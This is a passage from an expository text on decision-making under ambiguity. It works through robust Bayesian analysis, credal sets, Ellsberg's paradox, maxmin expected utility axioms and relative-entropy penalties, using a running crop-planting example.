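A farmer who plants A with probability q averages 4 + q under the guess and gets 6 − 6q in a dry year. To meet a floor of c, for any c up to 30/7, the farmer sets q = 1 − c/6 and averages 5 − c/6. Raising the floor by one unit lowers the average by a sixth of a unit, so λ = 1/6 and ε = 1/7. At this ε every mixture from q = 2/7 to q = 1 has the same contaminated value. Setting ε may therefore leave the choice of mixture open where setting c would determine it.

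Without randomisation, a floor can select an option that no value of ε would select. Suppose the farmer could also plant a crop that pays 7.8 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, which averages 4.4 under the guess. With a floor of 1, this crop is the best choice because A fails the floor and B averages only 4. But its contaminated value is higher than A's only when ε is above 0.375, and higher than B's only when ε is below about 0.286.

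### Asking whether the conclusion survives

In 1964, Peter Huber had applied contamination to the data instead of the prior. In his model, most measurements follow a normal distribution, but a fraction ε may come from almost any distribution, for example because someone misread an instrument. His estimate of the centre treats measurements near the middle much as an ordinary average does and limits the influence of distant ones. It minimises the largest long-run variance over a set of symmetric contaminations. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* quotes his 1981 book, where Huber defines robustness as insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions and concludes that the optimally robust procedure must be "a minimax procedure of some kind".

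In robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger did much to develop in the 1980s, the analyst often just computes the answer under every prior in a set and checks whether it changes. If it doesn't, the disagreement about priors doesn't affect the answer, and the analyst doesn't need a worst-case rule. If it does, the analyst reports the range of answers and may look for more evidence.

With the forecast that is right 80% of the time, a forecast of "dry" raises a prior of 0.4 to a posterior of 0.73 and a prior of 0.7 to 0.90. Both posteriors are above 4/7, so B is the better choice for every prior in the agronomists' range. After a forecast of "wet", the posteriors run from 0.14 to 0.37, and A is the better choice for every prior. The farmer should therefore follow the forecast whichever agronomist is right. Before the forecast, the same disagreement was enough to change the choice of crop,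 so whether a set of priors is wide or narrow depends on the decision being made.

The same method can yield a bound when the answers differ. Casella and Roger Berger (1987) discuss a result of James Berger and Thomas Sellke on significance tests. A *p-value* is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. James Berger and Sellke looked for the lowest posterior probability that any prior in a class could give to the hypothesis. For many classes, it was far above the p-value.

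A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the hypothesis is that a mean is exactly zero, and the estimate lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, giving a p-value of 0.05. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of one half, its posterior probability is lowest when the other half is placed entirely on a mean equal to the estimate. The data are then exp(1.96²/2), or about 6.8, times as likely under the alternative as under the hypothesis, so the posterior probability of the hypothesis is 1/7.8, or about 0.13. No prior that gives the hypothesis a probability of one half can therefore bring its posterior probability down to 0.05.

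Casella and Berger find the argument compelling but object that it covers only *point* hypotheses, those that pick out one exact value, and they think that statisticians misuse tests of such hypotheses. For the one-sided hypothesis that a normal mean is not above zero, a flat prior gives a posterior probability equal to the p-value, so the gap between the two vanishes for any class that includes or approaches that prior. A robust Bayesian bound holds for every prior in the class, but it still depends heavily on the choice of class and hypothesis.

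### When the set is the belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley used sets of priors to represent beliefs that are themselves indeterminate. A statistician who checks sensitivity, by contrast, may think that one prior is right but that nobody has managed to write it down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, Levi distinguished indeterminate beliefs from precise beliefs that someone reports badly, and argued that the indeterminate ones are the interesting case. Walley made a similar distinction between real indeterminacy and an unknown correct probability. On their view, questioning someone more carefully need not shrink the set of priors.

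Levi called the set a *credal set*. In the encyclopedia's analogy, each distribution is the opinion of one committee member, and the committee as a whole is the believer. Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* works largely with lower expectations, which he interprets as prices. For the agronomists' set, crop A has a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 6. A farmer with that set would pay up to 3 for A's harvest and sell it for 6 or more, but is not committed to trading at prices in between. Augustin notes that the set and its interval-valued expectations determine each other, so the designer may specify either.

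However, intervals for separate events can lose information. *Imprecise probability foundations*, a set of teaching slides (Quaeghebeur, 2026), gives an example in which eight people take a blood test that can't tell group A from group B. Five people have group A or B, one has group AB and two have group O. If the observed frequencies are taken as probabilities, the probability of group A is between 0 and 5/8, and so is the probability of group B. The separate intervals don't show that these two probabilities must add up to 5/8.

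A credal set doesn't by itself determine a choice. Three rules for using one are:

- **Worst case:** choose an option with the highest lower expectation, as in Gamma-minimax.
- **E-admissibility** (Levi): permit any option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Maximality** (Walley): permit any option unless some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

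Between A and B, the worst-case rule picks B. The other two rules permit both crops, because A is better when p is below 4/7 and B is better when p is above it. Suppose a greenhouse crop that pays 4 in any year is also available.

| Crop | Expected payoff at p = 0.4 | Expected payoff at p = 0.7 | Worst-case choice | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
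| B | 3.6 | 4.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse | 4 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |

The greenhouse crop is never best, because crop A beats it when p is below 0.6 and crop B beats it when p is above 0.5. But neither crop beats it for every p in the range, so it is maximal. It also has the best guarantee.

Whether the farmer should plant the greenhouse crop depends on what the set of priors means. If one p in the range is correct but unknown, the greenhouse crop certainly does not have the highest expected payoff. The farmer can know this without knowing which of the other crops is better, so a farmer who wants a guarantee may still plant it. Levi's rule forbids this. Randomising removes the conflict. The mixture with a 2/7 chance of A has an expected payoff of 30/7 under every p, which is more than the greenhouse crop's 4, so the greenhouse crop is no longer maximal or the best worst-case choice.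 More generally, E-admissibility and maximality agree when the credal set is closed and convex and the agent may randomise over finitely many options.

Levi's rule also depends on the shape of the set. If the set contained only the agronomists' own numbers, 0.4 and 0.7, a greenhouse crop that paid 4.5 would not be E-admissible. If the set also contained the values between them, the crop would be E-admissible, because it is best at p = 0.6. The worst-case rule gives the same result for both sets, because an expected payoff is always lowest at either 0.4 or 0.7.

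Defenders of leaving several options open think that it describes the situation correctly and is not a failure to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from indecision, where the agent has made no such judgement. If the farmer were indifferent between A and B, an extra 0.1 on A in every year would make the farmer prefer A. Under E-admissibility or maximality, both crops remain permissible even with the extra 0.1.

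The farmer must still choose among the E-admissible options. Levi used a further criterion, such as the lowest payoff each option could bring, which here favours B. Augustin mentions another possibility, a weighted average of the lower and upper expectations. With a weight of α on the upper one, A scores 3 + 3α and B scores 3.6 + 1.2α, so A scores higher when α exceeds 1/3. Both methods require the designer to supply something that the credal set doesn't contain.

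Even the worst-case rule can fail to decide. Quaeghebeur's slides give two treatments with the following effectiveness.

| | Group A | Group B | Group AB | Group O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An expensive test would have shown that three people had group A and two had group B, and treatment 2 would then have had the higher expected effectiveness, 0.4625 against 0.45. With the cheap test, each treatment's expected effectiveness lies between 0.425 and 0.4875. One rises as the other falls when the split between A and B changes, so all three rules permit either treatment. Choosing between the treatments with a fair coin gives an expected effectiveness of about 0.456 whatever the split, which is higher than the 0.425 that each treatment guarantees.

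### The distribution of greatest entropy

A worst-case agent with a credal set can sometimes be replaced by a Bayesian with one well-chosen member of it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, identify that member. Let L(P, a) be the expected loss of act a under distribution P. Their *generalised entropy* is the loss that remains when the agent knows P and acts as well as possible:

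$$H(P)=\inf_a L(P,a).$$

H is the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the distribution can achieve, so it depends on the decision problem. If the act is to announce a distribution q and the loss is −log q(x) when x occurs, H is the Shannon entropy. If the act is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, H is the variance.

Suppose there are finitely many states, the loss is bounded, and the set of distributions is closed and convex. Then some distribution P\* in the set has the greatest entropy, and that entropy equals the infimum of the worst-case expected loss over randomised acts. If the loss profiles of randomised acts also form a closed set, as they do when there are finitely many acts, some randomised act attains this infimum and is a Bayes act for P\*. The reasoning is the same as for Wald's least favourable prior, except that Nature must now choose from the given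 set of distributions.

For the two crops, measure loss as the shortfall from 10. Crop A then has an expected loss of 10p and B of 8 − 4p, so

$$H(p)=\min(10p,\;8-4p).$$

This rises to a peak of 40/7 at p = 4/7 and then falls. If the set runs from 0.2 to 0.5, the entropy is greatest at 0.5, where A is the only Bayes act and also the robust choice. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.7, P\* is the least favourable prior from Wald's problem, which doesn't determine the robust mixture. Grünwald and Dawid give a starker example, in which an agent guesses one of two outcomes and loses 1 if wrong. Over all distributions, the entropy is greatest at one half, where every way of guessing is a Bayes act, so knowing P\* doesn't help to find the robust one.

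The crop example also shows why the set must be convex. If the set contains only p = 0.4 and p = 0.7, the entropies are 4 and 5.2, so P\* would be 0.7, and its Bayes act is B. But B has an expected loss of 6.4 at p = 0.4, while the 2/7 mixture has an expected loss of 40/7, about 5.71, at either value. The robust act is therefore not a Bayes act for either distribution in the set.

P\* also does not represent the agent's belief in any lasting sense, because it depends on the decision problem. Suppose the farmer with the 0.4-to-0.7 set must also publish a probability of a dry year, and is penalized by the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the announced probabilities and what happens. The entropy for that problem is 2p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.5. The robust announcement is therefore 0.5, while the robust planting decision is a Bayes act for 4/7, even though the evidence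 and the credal set are the same.

The logarithmic case gives a reason for the older *maximum entropy principle*, under which an agent who knows only certain averages adopts the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy. Suppose that a season has 0, 1 or 2 storms and the designer knows only that the mean is 10/7. The maximum entropy distribution gives these outcomes probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A forecaster who announces this distribution has a loss of log₂7 − x when x storms occur. The expected loss depends only on the true mean, so it is about 1.38 for every distribution in the set. No other announcement has a lower worst case, because any other announcement has a higher expected loss if the number of storms follows the maximum entropy distribution.

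Grünwald and Dawid present the result as a mathematical link between maximising entropy and guarding against the worst case, and take no position on whether anyone should do either. They warn that the known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also applies to their generalised version of maximum entropy.

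## Ellsberg's urns and the axioms for worst-case expected utility, 1961 to 2010

Statisticians turned to sets of priors because they wanted guarantees or could not settle on one distribution, while many economists used them to explain how people bet. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing depending on the ball's colour. Let b be the probability of black.

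| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning | Lowest chance if b is between 0 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. An agent with one prior picks the bet with the better chance of winning, however much they value the $100. Choosing red over black therefore requires r > b, and choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts r > b. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ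 only in that yellow loses in the first pair and wins in the second.

A set of priors fits both choices. In the last column of the table, red has a better guarantee than black, and "black or yellow" has a better one than "red or yellow". A narrower range for b gives the same two choices as long as it has values on both sides of 1/3.

Wald's rule doesn't explain the pattern, because every bet pays nothing for at least one colour. Minimax regret doesn't either, because making yellow a win for both bets in a pair doesn't change their regrets. Ellsberg thought people were responding to the *ambiguity* of their information, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. He wrote that they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect it to happen. His formula is a weighted average of the expected payoff under the best estimate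 and the lowest expected payoff over a set of reasonable distributions. This is Hodges and Lehmann's compromise with a set of priors in place of all possible states.

### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg's evidence came from conversations with colleagues and seminar audiences. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) compiles 40 experiments with urns like Ellsberg's. The share of subjects who avoided ambiguity ranged from 8% to 93% and averaged 56.6%. In the experiments that could distinguish strict preference from indifference, the average was 51.2%.

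Some of this spread may come from the experimental designs. Experimenters often ask for several choices and pay for one of them at random. Suppose a subject bets on black in one choice and on "red or yellow" in the other. The chance of winning is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2, whatever b is. The typical pattern, red and then "black or yellow", also wins with a chance of 1/2. A worst-case agent who treats the two choices as one gamble is therefore indifferent between the typical pattern and its opposite. *Randomize at your own Risk* cites several theoretical arguments that this payment method makes ambiguity aversion impossible to observe, but adds that some subjects may treat each choice separately.

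Oechssler and Roomets therefore gave each subject a single choice. To rule out the suspicion that an experimenter had rigged the urn, they had students hammer nails into a board without knowing why. Rubber balls bouncing down between the nails determined how many marbles in the urn were yellow and how many were blue. In one version, 9 of the 30 marbles were green. Someone who considers yellow and blue equally likely expects 10.5 of each, so a subject who bets on green gives up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity. About 40% of subjects were averse to ambiguity, and about 25% made choices that favoured it. Aversion was about as common when a person, instead of the balls, had determined the mixture.

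Ambiguity aversion also depends on how experimenters present the bets. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found it when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it seemed to disappear when people evaluated only one of them.

People also avoid an unknown urn when it gives them at least as good a chance of winning as a known one. Suppose they win if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, match in colour. If a share p of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1/2 for an urn with equal numbers and higher for any other mixture. A worst-case agent would be indifferent or prefer the unknown urn, but many subjects choose the urn with equal numbers. Sets of priors therefore do not fully explain people's choices.

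### Is the pattern a mistake?

Ellsberg cared less about how many people violated the axioms than about what they did after seeing that their choices conflicted with them. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would obey the axioms. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Howard Raiffa was tempted to violate them, felt guilty and analyzed the problem further. Savage stood by his violations when Ellsberg last tested him.

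Raiffa argued in reply in 1961 that the pattern is a mistake. His argument compares two tickets. The first gives a bet on red if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives a bet on black for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. Someone with the typical preferences likes the first ticket's bet better whichever way the coin lands, and so should prefer that ticket. But each ticket wins with a chance of exactly 1/2 whatever colour is drawn, so there is no reason to prefer either one.

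Raiffa's argument assumes that someone who prefers each part of a mixture must prefer the whole. A worst-case agent rejects this. If b can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a bet on black guarantees a winning chance of 0 and a bet on "red or yellow" guarantees 1/3, which average 1/6. Their even mixture guarantees 1/2, because the two bets hedge each other and b cancels out. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" have known chances, so mixing them hedges nothing. If hedging is a good reason to value a mixture above its parts, then, Raiffa's argument does not show that the typical bettor is mistaken. Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that the coin either changed the problem or led to preferences he did not find compelling.

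### The theorem of 1989

A rule that fits some bets could still lead to bad choices in other decisions. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) found conditions on preferences that hold exactly when an agent follows the worst-case rule.

They use a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. An act f assigns to each state s a lottery f(s) with known odds. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's with probability 1 − α, where α is always strictly between 0 and 1. The notation f ≿ g means that the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means strictly better, and f ∼ g means equally good.

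| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive |
| Certainty independence | f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h, for every constant act h | Mixing both acts with the same constant act preserves their order |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β between 0 and 1 | No act is so good or bad that a tiny chance of it settles every choice |
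| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f | Mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent to everything |

The first five axioms hold if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions such that

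$$f\succsim g\iff \min_{P\in C}\int u(f(s))\,dP(s)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in C}\int u(g(s))\,dP(s).$$

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery f(s), and the integral is a weighted sum when there are finitely many states. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. With the sixth axiom, C is unique too. This rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, is the Gamma-minimax criterion, but an agent who satisfies the axioms need not have started with a set of priors.

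Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. Anscombe and Aumann require that mixing two acts with any third act h, constant or not, preserve their order. Under that stronger requirement, C contains a single distribution and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

Ellsberg's bets produce a reversal of preference that full independence forbids but the weaker axiom, certainty independence, allows. An even mixture of a bet on red and a bet on yellow gives an even chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, exactly like an even mixture of "red or yellow" with nothing. Likewise, an even mixture of bets on black and yellow equals an even mixture of "black or yellow" with nothing. The typical bettor prefers red to black but prefers the black mixture to the red one, so mixing with yellow reverses the order. Certainty independence allows this because a bet on yellow is not constant and can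 hedge a bet on black.

The same distinction explains why a subsidy paid on both crops only in dry years changed the maximin farmer's choice, whereas the same sum paid every year would not have changed it.

Uncertainty aversion determines the direction of the departure from Bayesian theory. With b between 0 and 2/3, a bet on black or on yellow has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, while an even mixture of the two wins with a chance of 1/3 whatever the value of b. An agent who judged acts by their *best* expected utility over the same set would satisfy every other axiom, but would value each bet at 2/3 and the mixture at 1/3, and so would avoid hedging.

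Gilboa and Schmeidler defend certainty independence, the weaker independence axiom, partly on the ground that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences. This argument supports certainty independence but doesn't justify rejecting the stronger axiom, which they reject because it does not account for hedging.

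### Why the axioms produce a set

Among constant acts, certainty independence is ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utility function u. Each remaining act is exactly as good as some lottery, by continuity and monotonicity, and the utility of that lottery serves as the act's value. It depends only on the act's list of utilities, one for each state. Let V(a) be the value of the list a. The axioms then imply, for any constant c and any positive number k,

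$$V(a+c)=V(a)+c,\qquad V(ka)=kV(a),\qquad V(a+b)\ge V(a)+V(b).$$

The two equations come from certainty independence, and the inequality comes from uncertainty aversion. If a and b have the same value, their even mixture is worth at least as much as either, and doubling that mixture gives the inequality. If their values differ, adding a constant to the lower-valued one makes them equal, so the same argument applies, and subtracting the constant at the end gives the inequality for a and b.

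V is therefore concave, and a concave function equals, at each point, the lowest of its tangent planes. Each plane's coefficients are nonnegative, because V never falls when the utilities rise, and sum to one, because adding c to every utility adds c to V. So each plane is an expected utility under some probability distribution, and C is the closed convex set that these distributions generate. Gilboa and Schmeidler find the planes by separating two convex sets, as in the proof that a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior.

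Uniqueness follows from another separation argument. Suppose two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences with the same u, and P belonged to only one of them. Some act would then have a lower worst-case value under the set containing P than under the other. But the two values must be equal, because each is the utility of the lottery that the agent considers as good as the act.

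An observer could in principle work out the set from a person's choices. If the person finds a bet on black as good as a known 1/6 chance of $100, then the lowest b in the set is 1/6. If the same holds for a bet on yellow, the lowest probability of yellow is also 1/6, so the highest b is 2/3 − 1/6, or 1/2.

### Probabilities that do not add up

David Schmeidler had already proposed a different representation. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), one number v(E) measures the agent's confidence in each event E, but the numbers need not add up. In the urn, v could be 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Such a v is called a *capacity*. To value an act, list the states from best to worst, with utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ, and set uₙ₊₁ to 0. The *Choquet integral* is

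$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-u_{i+1})\,v(\{s_1,\dots,s_i\}).$$

If v is an ordinary probability distribution, this equals the expected utility. Schmeidler's main axiom keeps independence for *comonotonic* acts, those that never rank two states in opposite orders and so can't hedge each other. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so this axiom implies certainty independence.

A capacity v is convex if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Choquet expected utility then equals the worst-case expected utility over all distributions that give each event A probability at least v(A). But a designer can't describe every set of priors with a convex capacity. In the season with 0, 1 or 2 storms and a known mean of 10/7, a contract that pays one unit per storm has an expected payoff of 10/7 under every distribution in the set, so a maxmin agent values it at 10/7. The lowest probability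 of at least one storm is 5/7, and the lowest probability of two is 3/7. A Choquet agent who uses these as the capacities of the two events values the contract at 5/7 + 3/7 = 8/7. The value is lower because v contains only a separate bound for each event, which loses information here as it did for the blood groups.

### Declining to compare

Bewley (2002) gives up completeness instead, in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986. The model keeps all the other standard Anscombe–Aumann axioms, including full independence (Hill, 2016). The agent again has a set C of distributions, but prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in C. If each act has higher expected utility under some distribution in C, the agent has no preference either way.

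Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. If p can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, none of crop A, crop B and the greenhouse crop that always pays 4 is better than another for every p. Three farmers with these beliefs who now grow different crops would therefore all carry on as before, whereas maxmin farmers who can't randomise would all plant the greenhouse crop. So a designer who uses Bewley's rule must also specify a status quo, or some other way to choose when the probabilities disagree about which option is better.

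*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives both rules from one set of priors. It gives the agent two preference relations, one for *objectively rational* choices, which the agent can convince others are right, and one for *subjectively rational* choices, which others can't convince the agent are wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective relation must be complete because the agent still has to act.

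They require full independence only of the objective relation. Suppose f pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, g pays the reverse, and the agent knows nothing about which state is likelier. The agent might treat f and g as equal because it has no reason to favour either. An even mixture of f and g pays 1/2 on average in each state, whereas a mixture of f with itself is still f. An agent who prefers the mixture with g to f violates independence, but can defend the choice on the grounds that the mixture's average payoff doesn't depend on the unknown state.

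Two conditions connect the relations:

- **Consistency:** if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively at least as good too.
- **Caution:** if f is a constant act and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Together with the basic axioms for each relation, these conditions imply that the objective relation is unanimity over a set C of distributions and the subjective relation is the worst case over the same C. Crop A, whose expected payoff is between 3 and 6 depending on p, illustrates why. A is at least as good as a sure 3 under every distribution in C, so by consistency the farmer ranks it at least that high. A is worse than a sure 3.1 under some distribution in C, so by caution the farmer takes the sure 3.1. The same argument applies to any sure payoff above 3, so A is worth exactly 3 to the farmer.

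Uncertainty aversion follows from these axioms and need not be assumed. If caution also breaks ties in favour of the constant act, the subjective relation need only be assumed complete, transitive and continuous, and its other properties follow. The result depends mainly on caution, which Gilboa and colleagues admit is extreme. Without caution, the subjective relation can use a smaller set of priors inside C. If that relation also satisfies full independence, the smaller set contains only one prior. A Bayesian and a worst-case agent can therefore accept the same proofs and differ only in how they choose when there is no proof.

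### Whose set is it?

The set C in the 1989 theorem summarises an agent's choices. Gilboa and colleagues point out that it need not match any set of distributions that someone gave the agent, or even one the agent has in mind. A designer usually starts instead with a set, such as the agronomists' range, and asks what the agent should do with it.

In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) model an agent who ranks pairs (𝒫, f), where 𝒫 is a given set of distributions that contains the true one and f is an act. The agent can thus compare a bet on an urn of known composition with the same bet on one of unknown composition. Under axioms close to those of 1989, the agent values f by its worst-case expected utility over a selected set φ(𝒫).

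Two further axioms keep the selected set φ(𝒫) inside 𝒫. An agent given one exact distribution must use it, and if one act is at least as good as another under each single distribution in 𝒫, it must be at least as good under 𝒫. The selected set can then range from one member of 𝒫, which gives a Bayesian choice, to all of 𝒫, which gives Gamma-minimax. With one more axiom, one agent is more averse to imprecision than another exactly when its selected set always contains the other's, even if they differ in their attitude to ordinary risk.

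A stricter version of the model shrinks 𝒫 towards its centre s(𝒫):

$$\varphi(\mathcal P)=(1-\varepsilon)\{s(\mathcal P)\}+\varepsilon\,\mathcal P .$$

For a range of probabilities, the centre is the midpoint. With the agronomists' range of 0.4 to 0.7, crop A is worth 4.5 − 1.5ε and crop B is worth 4.2 − 0.6ε, so a farmer who doesn't randomise will plant B when ε is above 1/3. A designer who specifies only the range therefore hasn't fully specified the objective, unless the agent is to guard against the whole range.

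Taking the worst case over all of 𝒫 can discard useful information. Gajdos and colleagues compare a bet on black from an urn with only black and white balls to a bet on red from an urn with four possible colours, both in unknown proportions. The worst-case value of each bet is zero. When ε is below 1, the centre also affects the value, and the two-colour bet is worth twice as much as the four-colour bet.

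### Belief mixed with caution

An observer can't tell from a wide C whether a person is very unsure or very cautious. *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi, 2005) shows this with Ellsberg's urn. Bets that fit the worst case over values of b from 1/6 to 1/2 also fit someone who considers every value from 0 to 2/3 and gives weight 3/4 to the worst expected utility and 1/4 to the best. Under either account, a bet on black is worth the same as a 1/6 chance of winning. The shrinking model with ε = 1/2 and the full range also gives the same choices. The uniqueness result doesn't help, because it identifies the set only if the agent's rule is the plain worst case.

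Siniscalchi replies by defining a *plausible prior* without reference to any rule. A prior is plausible if, within some collection of acts, the person behaves like a Bayesian with that prior and no other. In the urn, this person uses b = 1/6 for every act that pays at least as much on black as on yellow, and b = 1/2 for every act that pays at least as much on yellow as on black. Both accounts therefore give the same two plausible priors. These priors guide the person's choices, but we can't tell from them whether the person considers b = 0 possible.

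Changing the information gives a better test. If the person learns that the urn holds at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls, b must lie between 2/9 and 4/9. With ε = 1/2, a bet on black becomes worth a 5/18 chance of winning (about 0.28), up from 1/6. The 1989 theorem can't be used to predict this change, because it doesn't connect C to what the person knows. A designer who supplies the set can separate information from caution even more easily, because the designer chooses both.

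Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji separate caution from information differently. Their agent applies a curved function to the expected utility under each prior and then averages the results, so the two layers of probability can't be reduced to one. Suppose the farmer trusts the agronomists equally and uses the function −1/x. Crop A, with expected payoffs of 6 and 3, is then as good as a sure 4. Crop B, with 3.6 and 4.8, is as good as about 4.11, so the farmer plants B, although a plain average favours A. If every payoff rises by 10, the farmer switches to A, which violates certainty independence. Gajdos and colleagues also object that the agent's beliefs in this model are still subjective, so the model separates caution from information only if those beliefs match the information given.

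## Penalising departures from a reference model, 1990s to 2026

A set of priors has a sharp boundary, so a farmer who allows any probability of a dry year from 0.4 to 0.7 guards fully against 0.70 but not at all against 0.71. In the 1990s the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began to adapt a method from control engineering that avoids this boundary. The designer chooses a reference model and a penalty for departing from it, so distributions matter less the further they are from the reference.

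Hansen and Sargent trace the method to work by David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981. Engineers had usually assumed that the shocks to a system were independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and they wanted controls that would still work if that assumption was wrong. Economists use the method to describe people who doubt their own model. Adam (2002) notes in *On the Relation between Robust and Bayesian Decision Making* that the method is popular partly because a slight preference for robustness can explain much of the extra return that shares earn over safe assets.

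### The penalised objective

Let P be the reference model, t a positive price, and u the payoff of an act in each state. The value of the act is

$$V_t(u)=\min_Q\;\{E_Q[u]+t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\},$$

where KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy of Q from P. One can picture an opponent who picks Q to lower the expected payoff but pays t for each unit of relative entropy. A high price keeps Q close to P, and a low one lets it go far.

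The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z = E_P[exp(−u/t)], and define a new distribution by

$$Q^*(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)\,e^{-u(\theta)/t}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms gives u = −t log(Q\*/P) − t log Z. Substituting this for u in the objective gives, for any Q,

$$E_Q[u]+t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*)-t\log Z .$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q\*, and

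$$V_t(u)=-t\log E_P\big[e^{-u/t}\big].$$

In the worst-case distribution Q\*, each state's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows as the payoff falls, and the results are rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Hansen and Sargent call this *exponential tilting*.

For the two crops, take p = 1/2 as the reference probability of a dry year.

| Price t | Value of A | Tilted p for A | Value of B | Tilted p for B |
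|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4.38 | 0.62 | 3.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 0.73 | 3.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 0.88 | 3.61 | 0.31 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the penalty weight t is infinite, the farmer is an ordinary Bayesian. As t approaches zero, a crop's value approaches its worst payoff. When t is large, the value is close to the mean payoff minus the variance divided by 2t. Crop A loses value faster than B as t falls, because its variance is 25 and B's is 4, and a farmer who doesn't randomise switches from A to B when t falls below about 10.03.

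The value V_t also gives a lower bound on an act's expected payoff under any Q. By the definition of the minimum, that payoff is at least V_t − t KL(Q, P), so the guarantee weakens as Q moves further from P. At t = 20, crop A's expected payoff is at least 4.38 − 20 KL(Q, P). If the true p is 0.6, this bound is 3.98 and A's expected payoff is 4.

If the farmer may randomise, the best probability of planting A is (4 + t log(4/3))/14 for any t up to about 34.8. It is 0.39 at t = 5 and approaches Wald's 2/7 as t approaches 0. The tilted distribution for the best mixture is p = 4/7 throughout that range. As with Wald's rule, the best mixture is a Bayes rule for this worst-case distribution.

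The method has two limitations. First, a state to which P gives probability zero keeps probability zero in every distribution with finite relative entropy, so a farmer whose reference model rules out floods gets no protection from them, whatever the penalty weight t. Second, if payoffs have no lower bound, t can be too small for the method to be usable. When the loss is the square of a standard normal error, for example, E_P[exp(−u/t)] is infinite for t of 2 or less, so the value of the act is minus infinity.

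### A price or a hard limit?

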